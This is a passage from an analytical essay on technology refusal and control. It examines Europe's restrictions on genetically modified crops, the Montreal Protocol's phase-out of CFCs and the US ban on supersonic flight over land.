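Austria refused genetically modified (GM) crops about as firmly as it refused its reactor. In April 1997 about 1.2 million Austrians, roughly a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against them, and Austrian farmers have never grown them commercially. Most of the European Union has kept them out too, while farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina plant them on more than nine tenths of their soybean land. Engineers make these plants by transgenesis, the insertion of a gene from a species the plant could not breed with. Most GM crops survive a weedkiller sprayed over the whole field, make a protein that kills insects, or do both.

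### From a halt to a right to refuse

Under the EU rules of the 1990s, a company that wanted to sell a GM crop applied to one national government. If other governments objected, all the governments voted, and larger countries had more votes. The last approvals came in 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes, and 26 were enough to deny a proposal the majority it needed.

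The opposing governments' votes alone need not have ended approvals, because when governments were deadlocked the law left the decision to the European Commission, the EU's executive. In January 1997 the Commission used this power to approve an insect-resistant maize that only the French government supported. After 1999 it stopped using the power. The moratorium was deliberate, though no law ever imposed it.

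Meanwhile the EU rewrote its law. Directive 2001/18 required a risk assessment for each crop, limited approvals to ten years and made companies monitor their crops after release. Two regulations in 2003 required companies to keep records that let inspectors trace GM products through the supply chain, and to label food and feed made from GM crops, with an allowance for accidental traces of up to 0.9 percent. The labelling rule covers cooking oil even when it contains no detectable modified DNA, but it doesn't cover meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed.

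The moratorium ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import. The United States, Canada and Argentina had already complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" between June 1999 and August 2003, in general and on 24 of the 27 products in dispute. It also found that nine national bans in six countries lacked an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether Europe's approval law was legal.

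The ruling had little effect. The general halt had already ended, and in December 2006 and again in 2009, environment ministers voted down Commission proposals to make Austria lift its ban on growing GM maize. In 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, then suspended the request. In Barrett's theory, trade penalties make countries join in restraint. The WTO penalties would have punished restraint instead, but nobody imposed them.

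Before 2015, national bans on GM crops had a weak legal basis, because a government had to show new evidence of a risk and the EU's food safety agency usually found none. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) gave governments two ways to refuse a crop without such evidence. While an application is pending, a government can, without giving a reason, ask the company to leave its territory out. After approval, it can ban the crop on grounds other than safety, which according to EU Monitor include land use, farm policy and socioeconomic effects. In *Cultivation Restrictions for Genetically Modified Plants* (2016), the German law professor Gerd Winter thought this might begin a general rethinking of free trade rules.

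By the deadline of 3 October 2015, 19 of the 28 EU member states had asked to keep GM crops off all or part of their land, according to Down To Earth. Belgium asked only for Wallonia, and Britain for everywhere except England. According to AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015), the requests would change nothing in the fields, because none of the five countries then growing GM maize had made one.

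### Kept out of the fields, imported as feed

The only GM crop that farmers may grow in the EU is MON810, a maize that kills the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into the stalk. Spain has grown it since 1998 and has about 95 percent of the EU's GM area, according to *Spain* (Guerrero, 2025), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. The EU total in 2024 was 70,317 hectares, of which 906 were in Portugal and the rest in Spain, according to the French health and safety agency Anses. That was up from 48,225 hectares in 2023, but about half the 136,338 hectares of 2016.

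*Europe : les cultures transgéniques n'en finissent pas de disparaître*, from Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops, describes a collapse in MON810's share of Spanish maize, from 32 percent in 2014 to 16 percent in 2022. But the 2022 total includes maize cut green for silage, which the 2014 figure probably leaves out. Counting only grain maize, the 2022 share was about 21 percent, which is still a substantial fall.

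Farmers worldwide grew GM crops on 190.4 million hectares in 2019, the last year that the pro-GM organisation ISAAA counted. The consultancy AgbioInvestor puts the 2024 area at about 210 million hectares, so roughly one in every 3,000 hectares of GM crops is in the EU.

European farm animals eat far more GM crops than European farmers grow. The EU imported 20.6 million tonnes of soybean meal in 2024/25, the most in a decade, according to eFeedLink's *EU to receive nearly 20 million tonnes of soybean meal in 2025/26* (2026). Much of it comes from Brazil and Argentina, where nearly all soybeans are GM. Growing that much meal takes about 8.6 million hectares, at about 3 tonnes of beans per hectare and 0.8 tonnes of meal per tonne of beans. If nine tenths of the beans were GM, the imports would account for 7.7 million hectares of GM soy abroad, about 110 times the area of GM maize in the EU.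 Some of that land should count towards the oil pressed from the same beans, but the estimate leaves out the whole soybeans that European mills crush.

The European Commission continues to approve GM crops for import. On 16 December 2025 it cleared two maize varieties, a soybean and a rapeseed (Castaldi, 2025, *EU Commission Authorises and Renews Four GE Crops for Import*). Europe still allows the use of these crops, although it has refused to grow them.

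### Why Europeans said no

One common explanation for Europe's refusal is BSE, or mad cow disease. In March 1996 the British government, after years of saying beef was safe, admitted that the disease had probably infected humans. The first cargoes of American GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn, when few people were inclined to believe officials who said a new food was harmless.

The timing of the BSE scandal fits, but its geography doesn't fit well. Austria found its first case in 2001, four years after the petition. Britain had by far the most cases, yet its government was among the friendliest to GM crops, and its shoppers bought GM food after the scandal. From February 1996 two supermarket chains sold a tomato purée made from GM tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper, and it sold well for more than two years. Sales fell after August 1998, when a scientist said on television that GM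 potatoes had harmed rats, a claim that other scientists heavily criticised. By 1999 the supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own products. BSE may have made people quicker to believe such a warning, but it didn't by itself put them off GM food.

Business interests may also explain the refusal, since farmers and food companies that sell GM-free products have a market to protect. ARGE Gentechnik-frei, the trade body for Austria's GM-free food sector, wants the government to defend labelling in court (*Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung*, 2026). The organic farmers of BIO AUSTRIA (2026) say the cost of staying GM-free depends heavily on the law. But these groups developed largely after the refusal began, and Copa-Cogeca, the main European farm lobby, has supported looser rules for newer techniques.

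Trade gives the business explanation some support. During the moratorium, American maize exports to the EU, once worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, fell to almost nothing, while soybeans kept arriving. Protectionism would produce this pattern, since Europe grows a lot of maize and few soybeans. However, the timing of EU approvals explains it without any protectionist plan. The EU had approved the main GM soybean in 1996, before the moratorium, whereas American maize shipments contained varieties that it had not approved.

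The third explanation is that GM crops offered shoppers no benefit. A weedkiller-resistant soybean saves the farmer work, but the bread or margarine made from it is the same as before. The social psychologist George Gaskell and his colleagues analysed a European survey in 2004 and concluded that many people rejected GM food mainly because they saw no benefit in it, and that their view of the risks mattered less. Insulin from genetically modified microbes fits this explanation, since diabetics have used it since the 1980s without much protest. The purée fits only in part, because it was cheaper when people bought it but still cheaper when they stopped.

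The most likely explanation combines the first and third. Consumers gained nothing from GM food, so they needed little reason to avoid it, and after 1996 they had less faith in the officials who vouched for it. Farm and retail interests then helped sustain the refusal.

### What it cost

In 2014 the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22 percent on average and farmers' profits by 68 percent, while cutting pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in poor countries, where farmers often had no other good way to control insects, so the averages are a poor guide to what France would gain. In 2011 Julian Park and his colleagues at the University of Reading estimated that growing GM crops wherever they were useful would raise European farm incomes by €443 million to €929 million a year. That was between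 0.1 and 0.25 percent of the value of EU farm output, and less than 2 percent of what the EU spent on farm subsidies.

Those who think Europe was right to be cautious doubt even these gains. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no evidence in national data that GM crops had made American yields rise faster. Público's *El maíz transgénico retrocede 5.000 hectáreas en un año* reports that in trials by the regional government of Aragón, in Spain, conventional maize yielded at least as much as the GM variety MON810. Yet farmers in Aragón were growing the GM seed on more than 55 percent of their maize land.

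The trial results are compatible with the farmers' choices because the seed is a kind of insurance. Suppose the seed costs €40 more per hectare, the crop is worth €2,000 per hectare, and the corn borer destroys 20 percent of an unprotected crop in one year out of five. The average loss is 4 percent, or €80 per hectare, so the seed is worth buying. But a trial would find no difference in four years out of five, and the chance of three such years in a row is 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about half. The Aragón results are therefore weak evidence that the seed is useless, though they suggest that its advantage is modest.

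The case for caution is stronger on weeds than on health. American farmers who sprayed the same weedkiller on resistant crops year after year ended up with weeds it no longer killed, and had to use more chemicals. EU lawmakers give this as a reason for keeping weedkiller-resistant plants under strict rules. On health, the same National Academies review found no evidence that GM foods were less safe than others. People could not have known that in 1999, and genes that spread to wild plants are hard to recall, so refusal then fitted Collingridge's advice to avoid mistakes that are hard to reverse. After a quarter of a century of data, continued refusal on health grounds needs a different justification from the original one.

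### New genomic techniques

Since about 2012 breeders have been able to edit a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, most famously with CRISPR, without adding a gene from an unrelated species. The EU calls such methods new genomic techniques (NGTs). The EU's old GM law exempted plants that breeders had altered with radiation or chemicals, which change the DNA at random. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case that a French farmers' union helped to bring, that this exemption did not cover the newer techniques. A plant with one precise edit therefore faced the full GM rules, even though plants with thousands of random changes were exempt.

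The European Commission published a study in 2021 that found the existing GM law unsuitable for edited plants, and proposed a new law in July 2023. The Parliament and national governments agreed on a text in December 2025. On 17 June 2026 the Parliament adopted it by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *European Parliament adopts deregulation rules and rejects seed patent amendments* (2026). The new law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but according to the Commission, its rules apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old GM law.

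Difficulty of enforcement was one reason for the change. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), lawmakers note that laboratories cannot tell some edited plants from plants with a natural mutation. Inspectors could not prove that a shipment of such grain had been edited, so the old restriction depended on exporters' honesty.

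The law divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding, and it limits the size and number of genetic changes.

| | Transgenic and category 2 plants | Category 1 plants, from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Risk assessment and approval | A check that the plant meets the criteria |
| Label | On food and seed | On seed only |
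| National ban on growing | Allowed | Not allowed under GM law |
| Organic farming | Prohibited | Prohibited, except for unavoidable traces |

The law narrows the refusal considerably but doesn't end it. Any edited plant that resists weedkillers or makes a known insecticide goes into category 2, however small the edit, so the two traits that dominate GM farming in the Americas remain under the strict rules, as do all transgenic plants. The EU also still has no route for edited farm animals or microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). For category 1 plants, though, governments lose the right to refuse that they gained in 2015, and the food no longer carries the label that let shoppers avoid GM food.

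Some governments no longer want that right. Greece helped to lead the moratorium, but its governing party's members of the European Parliament voted for the new law, as the Greek outlet Dnews reports in *Η Σλοβακία δείχνει τον δρόμο για τα μεταλλαγμένα*. Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to annul the law. Eight GM-free companies and four farming associations have brought a separate case in the EU's General Court, according to taz's *Agrarverbände klagen gegen Gentechnikverordnung der EU*. Winter, the law professor who drafted their complaint, argues that counting altered DNA letters is a poor guide to risk, because a small change can have a large effect. He also argues that pollen from unlabelled plants will make it increasingly hard for GM-free businesses to guarantee their status. Neither court has ruled.

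### Judged by the five tests

The best evidence that farmers had an incentive to grow GM crops comes from France, where they planted about 22,000 hectares of MON810 in 2007, roughly four times as much as the year before. The French government banned it in early 2008. Germany, where farmers grew much less of it, followed in 2009. These two bans stopped farmers from growing a crop they had chosen to plant, which most of the 19 requests of 2015 did not.

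The law was only part of what kept the crops out. Czech, Slovak and Romanian farmers gave up MON810 although their governments allowed it. The companies and associations suing over the new law attribute the near absence of GM crops to "opposition from consumers and the market", according to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*. The US Department of Agriculture, which would like Europe to accept the crops, partly agrees. In a report reposted as Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021), the department blames activists who threaten to destroy crops and the difficulty of selling the harvest, though it attributes consumers' attitudes to fearmongering. Shoppers and supermarkets decided separately to avoid GM food, partly because they feared harm, and the labelling law made it possible for them to do so. These decisions were deliberate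 enough to count as a refusal, though no single authority imposed all of it.

Whether a refusal in one region counts as control depends on where the harm falls. Pollen that contaminates an organic field, or an insecticide that kills butterflies beside a maize field, does damage near the crop, so a country that bans the crop avoids that damage even if Brazil grows it. A ban does not stop forest clearance, heavy spraying or the power of a few seed companies abroad, and European buyers help to pay for them. Europe has therefore controlled the local harms but done little about the harms abroad. The case is good evidence that a large, rich region can decide what grows on its own land, but it is no evidence against the inevitability claim, since Kelly could say that the technology thrived elsewhere.

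Apart from Spain, Portugal and a few short-lived exceptions, Europe has refused to grow GM crops for the 28 years since the last approvals before the moratorium. Dafoe's theory of competition predicts growing pressure to give in, and that pressure may partly explain the new law, since its supporters talk about competitiveness. But the pressure was weak, because subsidies protected European farmers, the income they gave up was small, and livestock farmers could buy the same cheap feed as their competitors. Refusing imported GM feed as well would have cost much more, and few European governments have proposed it.

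In response, the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business to the United States in 2012, and Monsanto withdrew most of its applications to grow new GM crops in the EU in 2013. European farmers kept using conventional seed and, where insects were a problem, insecticide sprays. The refusal may also have increased greenhouse gas emissions. In 2022 Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim estimated that growing GM crops in Europe would cut these emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, equal to 7.5 percent of the emissions from EU farming, mainly because higher yields would mean clearing less land elsewhere. They took the yield gains from Qaim's earlier averages, so the true figure is probably lower.

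## CFCs: was the phase-out a refusal or a replacement?

A country can keep a GM crop off its own fields by banning it, whatever its neighbours plant, but no country acting alone could protect itself from CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons), because the gas from a spray can in Ohio also thins the ozone over Chile and Australia. Governments had to act together, and between 1987 and 2010 they ended almost all production. But people still have refrigerators, spray cans and foam cushions, so it isn't obvious that they gave anything up. Governments may have been able to ban CFCs only because chemists already had substitutes to sell.

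### What CFCs did

Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which could poison a family if a pipe leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist, looked for a safer fluid and settled on CFC-12, which is neither toxic nor flammable. The chemical company DuPont sold it as Freon. Manufacturers later used CFCs to propel sprays, blow bubbles into foam and clean circuit boards.

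CFCs are safe indoors because they hardly react with anything, and for the same reason they survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. There, as NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone again and again. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms, and it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The chlorine goes through two steps:

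Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can destroy more ozone. By the usual estimate, one atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound.

Ozone disappears much faster over Antarctica. In winter a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on the cloud particles turn stable chlorine compounds into reactive ones. When sunlight returns in September, it triggers reactions that destroy ozone and create the ozone hole, a region of very thin ozone that closes when the vortex breaks up.

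### From a theory to a treaty

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the theory that CFCs destroy ozone in *Nature*, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone. In 1975 DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they threatened health by damaging the ozone layer. American shoppers started buying fewer sprays, and Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its products the same year. In 1978 the US government banned nearly all CFC sprays, which had accounted for about half of American CFC use. Spray makers switched to propane, butane or hand pumps, which were cheaper.

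Then the effort stalled. Panels of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated eventual ozone loss at about 16 percent in 1979, 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. World CFC production had dipped but rose again as demand grew for foam, air conditioning and electronics.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Two months earlier, governments had signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but not to cutting CFCs. They agreed to cuts on 16 September 1987, when they adopted the Montreal Protocol.

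Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators deliberately left the ozone hole out of their discussions because scientists still disagreed about its cause. Aircraft measurements that pointed to chlorine as the cause came out two weeks after the signing. The hole must have frightened people anyway, but governments agreed to halve CFC use based on a theory. Collingridge thought that people usually see the need for control only once change has become expensive. In this case governments acted somewhat earlier, though CFCs were already in most American homes.

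### How the treaty works

The treaty set a timetable of cuts, measured against 1986, and its members soon tightened it.

| Meeting | Rich countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFC use by 1998 | Same cuts, ten years later |
| London, 1990 | End it by 2000 | End it by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End it by 1996 | End it by 2010 |

Just to stop the concentration of CFC-12 rising, people needed to cut emissions by nearly 80 percent, because the gas lasts about a century in the air. In 1987 the atmosphere held very roughly 9 million tonnes of it. Sunlight destroyed about 1 percent of that a year, or 90,000 tonnes, while people released more than 400,000 tonnes. Even at half that rate, emissions would have been more than twice what sunlight removed.

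An unusual voting rule let the members tighten the treaty quickly. A two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The trade rules fit Barrett's theory of self-enforcing treaties. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, then stop exporting CFCs to them, and then stop importing their refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. The treaty took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to commit alone. South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods to members, joined in 1992.

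The threat to trade was less persuasive for countries with a large home market. China and India stayed out at first, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the remedy. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund works through UN agencies, the World Bank and individual donor governments, according to *Expanding the Watch*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization. The fund still matters to the bargain. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reports that members negotiated into the early hours in Kigali in November 2026 before agreeing on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. Almost half of that is unspent money from earlier years.

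Money has also helped bring rule-breaking members into compliance. Russia couldn't meet the 1996 deadline, and other governments paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000. Cutting off trade would have punished Russia without giving it the means to comply.

### Which came first, the substitute or the rule?

DuPont sold about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so its conduct is the best evidence on whether the phase-out was a refusal or a replacement. The company studied substitutes in the late 1970s and wound the work down around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes on sale in about five years if regulation made them worth buying, and it supported international limits. In March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the science didn't justify drastic cuts. Later that month, a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that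 ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Some European negotiators suspected that DuPont had a substitute ready and wanted a treaty that would force everyone to buy it. Benedick reports the suspicion and rejects it. Edward Parson also finds little support for it in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the most detailed history of the negotiations. DuPont had no clear technical lead, and its British rival ICI was among the first to open a commercial plant for HFC-134a, the main substitute in refrigerators and cars. A better explanation is that American companies expected their own government to regulate them with or without a treaty, and preferred a treaty that also bound their European competitors. Dafoe expects competition to push rivals into adopting a technology, but in this case it led a company to support a ban.

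Benedick argues that the treaty created the market for substitutes by assuring companies that CFC sales would fall. Parson puts more weight on what happened after 1987. The treaty's members set up panels in which engineers from companies that used CFCs compared the alternatives they had tried. The panels found that users could cut faster than the timetable required, so governments shortened it, and more companies looked for alternatives. The two accounts complement each other. The electronics company Northern Telecom spent about $1 million to stop cleaning its circuit boards with CFCs and estimated that it saved about $4 million. That saving had been available for some time, but nobody looked for it until there was a deadline.

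Comparing the different uses gives a clearer answer than DuPont's story alone.

| Use | Was a replacement on sale when governments acted? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Yes, and it was cheaper | The United States ended nearly all use in 1978 |
| Cleaning circuit boards | Hardly any | Most large firms used water or stopped cleaning by the mid-1990s |
| Refrigerators and car air conditioning | No, though chemists knew of candidates | New models switched in the early and mid-1990s |
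| Asthma inhalers | No | Governments exempted them, and Americans could buy the last ones until 2013 |
| Fire extinguishers in aircraft (halons, related chemicals with bromine) | No | Rich countries stopped production in 1994, but airlines still use recycled halons |

So governments could act before a substitute was ready, as long as they had good reason to believe that companies could find one within a few years. Where companies didn't find one, governments made exceptions. DuPont's estimate of five years was informed, because the industry's candidates were chemical relatives of CFCs. We can't tell from the CFC case whether governments would have kept to the ban if the search had failed for refrigerators, which people would have been far less willing to give up than hairspray.

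### What the ban achieved

Members of the treaty have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole. WMO and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publish a joint assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if governments kept their policies. More recent estimates for the Antarctic are a little later, such as the 2070s in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*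 (2026) from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year doesn't show whether the treaty is working, because weather can change it more than the slow decline in chlorine does. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, averaging 9.6 million square miles, because the polar vortex was unusually strong. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, told NOAA (2026) that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

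In 2009 Newman and his colleagues modelled a world in which nobody had regulated the chemicals and their use had grown by 3 percent a year. By 2065 in the model, two thirds of the world's ozone had gone, and the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern summer. The chemistry is sound, but the scenario is an upper limit. At that rate, use would be ten times as large in 2065 as in 1987, and it is hard to believe that governments would have done nothing as more people got sunburned. The treaty still looks very good against the fairer comparison, a later and more hurried ban, which would have left far more CFCs in the air for a century.

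### The factories that went back to CFC-11

By 2010 every country's reported production of CFC-11, the gas once common in insulating foam, was close to zero. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that its concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, but the leaks should shrink over time, so somebody was probably making more. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north. Other pollutants that arrived with the gas at a station in Hawaii suggested the source was in eastern Asia.

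In 2019 Matthew Rigby and his colleagues compared spikes in CFC-11, measured downwind of the Chinese coast on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, with records of where the wind had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. This increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already got 18 Chinese foam companies to admit that they used CFC-11. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternative, which was becoming scarce because of the treaty.

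The Chinese government then inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. Two 2021 papers, by Montzka's and Rigby's groups and others, found that by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level, worldwide and in eastern China. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066* also reports this decline.

The breach was small, since 13,000 tonnes is under 4 percent of CFC-11 emissions at their 1980s peak. Yet it lasted about six years, and government reports didn't reveal it. Scientists caught it because CFC-11 spreads through the air and they were already measuring it for other reasons. Nobody could track the Soviet biological weapons programme that way. They could locate the source of the CFC-11 because it happened to lie upwind of two monitoring stations. Parts of the world have no such stations, and governments at the Kigali meeting in 2026 could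 not agree on terms for new ones or on stronger measures against illegal trade. Even a ban with good substitutes needs monitoring, because the old product can still be cheaper.

### Substitutes that warm the planet

In many products, companies replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then with HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons), which contain no chlorine. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) explains that HFCs spare the ozone layer but are very powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. CFC-12 warms it roughly seven times as much as HFC-134a, so the switch slowed global warming. But people were buying many more air conditioners, mainly in hot countries that were getting richer, and HFC emissions were on course to become a large problem by the middle of this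 century.

Governments responded in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which cuts HFCs gradually under the same treaty. Rich countries must reduce their use by 85 percent by 2036, and poorer countries have until the 2040s. According to a WMO bulletin, 164 parties had ratified it. The 2022 assessment estimated that Kigali would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The Ozone Secretariat's figure of up to 1°C also includes gains from more efficient cooling equipment.

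The autonomous technology thesis predicts this sort of sequence, in which solving one technical problem creates another. But scientists knew around 1990 that HFCs were greenhouse gases, and governments included them in the 1997 Kyoto climate treaty. In 1993 an East German company, working with Greenpeace, began selling refrigerators that used propane and butane, and European manufacturers soon adopted butane widely. American regulators, worried about fire, didn't allow it in household refrigerators until 2011. Winner's term, technological drift, describes the years before 2016 well, since people could foresee the harm and had alternatives for some uses. The Kigali agreement ended the drift that year, at least formally.

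HFC-23, a waste gas from making HCFC-22, is another example. Under a UN scheme to cut greenhouse gases, companies earned credits for destroying it, and the credits were worth so much that some factories had reason to make extra HCFC-22 just to have more HFC-23 to destroy. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013. HFC-23 is still a problem, because scientists measure more of it in the air than countries' reported emissions can account for.

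The treaty also exempts feedstock, the chemicals that factories use up as raw material. Governments had assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the researchers found feedstock use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent now escapes. They calculate that this could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. WMO's date is much earlier, 2040. The dates probably differ because the researchers track the chlorine and bromine in the air, while WMO's date is for ozone, which other changes in the atmosphere help to restore. Some of the feedstock goes into the refrigerants replacing HFCs. Governments could close this loophole by the same method they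 used for HFCs, but so far they haven't.

### The CFC case against the five tests

Manufacturers had an incentive to keep making CFCs. Sales were growing in the mid-1980s, and the Chinese foam makers showed that CFC-11 could still be profitable about 25 years after the treaty.

The decision was also deliberate. Governments acted in response to a harm. DuPont stopped its research when rules looked unlikely and resumed it when they looked likely, which is strong evidence that governments didn't merely require what manufacturers were about to do anyway. The phase-out therefore contradicts the claim that people cannot steer technology, though not Ellul's claim about the technical system as a whole.

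Whether the CFC phase-out was a refusal depends on what one counts as the technology. People refused a family of chemicals but kept refrigeration, which continued to spread. The episode is better described as steering a technology than refusing one, which explains why the ban cost so little.

Legal production of CFCs for most uses ended in rich countries in 1996 and in poorer countries in 2010, so the ban has held for between 16 and 30 years. It has to hold much longer, because old insulation and landfills still release CFCs, according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), and any new production would add to those emissions. The incentive to cheat will probably shrink as factories, equipment and skills adapt to other fluids, which is what a worldwide ban needs to last.

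HFCs did far less harm than the chemicals they replaced, but governments took more than 20 years to start limiting them.

The CFC ban is worldwide, unlike the restrictions on nuclear power and GM crops. Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, so CFC makers can't legally operate anywhere, and Kelly's point that a technology banned in one place will thrive in another doesn't apply. The strict inevitability claim holds only in the narrow sense that a few factories in China secretly made and used a banned chemical until scientists noticed.

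## Supersonic flight over land: how long do bans last?

The ban on CFCs has to hold for decades because the chemicals linger in the air. A sonic boom is over in a fraction of a second, so a government can ban supersonic flight and lift the ban later without much harm from the delay. The United States has barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over its land since 1973. In July 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, proposed to lift the ban. The proposal may be weaker support than it looks for Kelly's claim that bans only postpone technologies. The FAA would keep a strict limit on the noise that led to the ban, so the flights it would allow may not be the kind that Americans refused in 1973.

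### How a boom reaches the ground

An aircraft creates pressure waves that travel through the air at the speed of sound. When it flies faster than this, above Mach 1, it outruns the waves, and they pile up into shock waves. According to the FAA's 2026 proposal, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight*, the shocks from different parts of the aircraft merge on the way down into two, one at the nose and one at the tail. People below hear a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. The boom trails behind the aircraft for as long as it flies faster than sound, not just when it passes Mach 1.

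Engineers measure a boom by its overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, produced about 2 psf at the ground. That is a thousandth of normal air pressure, but the rise happens within a few milliseconds.

As a rule of thumb, the boom covers a strip one mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude. From 50,000 feet the strip is about 80 kilometres wide, so a flight from New York to Los Angeles would cover roughly 320,000 square kilometres, or 4 percent of the American mainland. If the 200 million Americans of 1970 had been spread evenly across the country, about 8 million would have heard each flight.

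### Eight booms a day in Oklahoma City

In 1964 the FAA tested whether people would put up with sonic booms. From 3 February to 30 July, military jets flew over Oklahoma City faster than sound, usually eight times a day, and made 1,253 booms. The FAA planned for boom pressures of 1 to 1.5 pounds per square foot in the first 12 weeks and 1.5 to 2 after that. The National Opinion Research Center interviewed nearly 3,000 residents three times. Early on, more than 90 percent said they could learn to live with eight booms a day, but by the end 73 percent said so and about a quarter said they could not. Residents made more than 15,000 complaints and nearly 5,000 claims for damage, mostly cracked glass and plaster. The FAA rejected most of the claims.

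The fall from 90 to 73 percent is hard to interpret because the booms got stronger over the same months that people might have been tiring of them. Conditions in Oklahoma City also favoured acceptance. An air force base and an FAA centre were among the main employers, residents knew the tests would end in the summer, and the jets didn't fly at night. A permanent airline service would probably have had less support. Even if people along the route had objected at the same rate as in Oklahoma City, eight flights a day between New York and Los Angeles would have been intolerable to about 2 million people.

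The FAA stressed the 73 percent when the results came out. It now says that a public backlash against its tests led to the ban. In *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, Maharishi (2026) attributes the ban to opinion surveys, and Aerospace America attributes it to complaints about annoyance and damage from military flights. All three explanations may be right, but most of the people surveyed in Oklahoma City had said they could cope, so officials were not simply obeying a majority. The minority who objected was large, angry and increasingly well organised. In 1967 the Harvard physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which campaigned against supersonic airliners in newspaper advertisements.

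### The vote of 1971 and the rule of 1973

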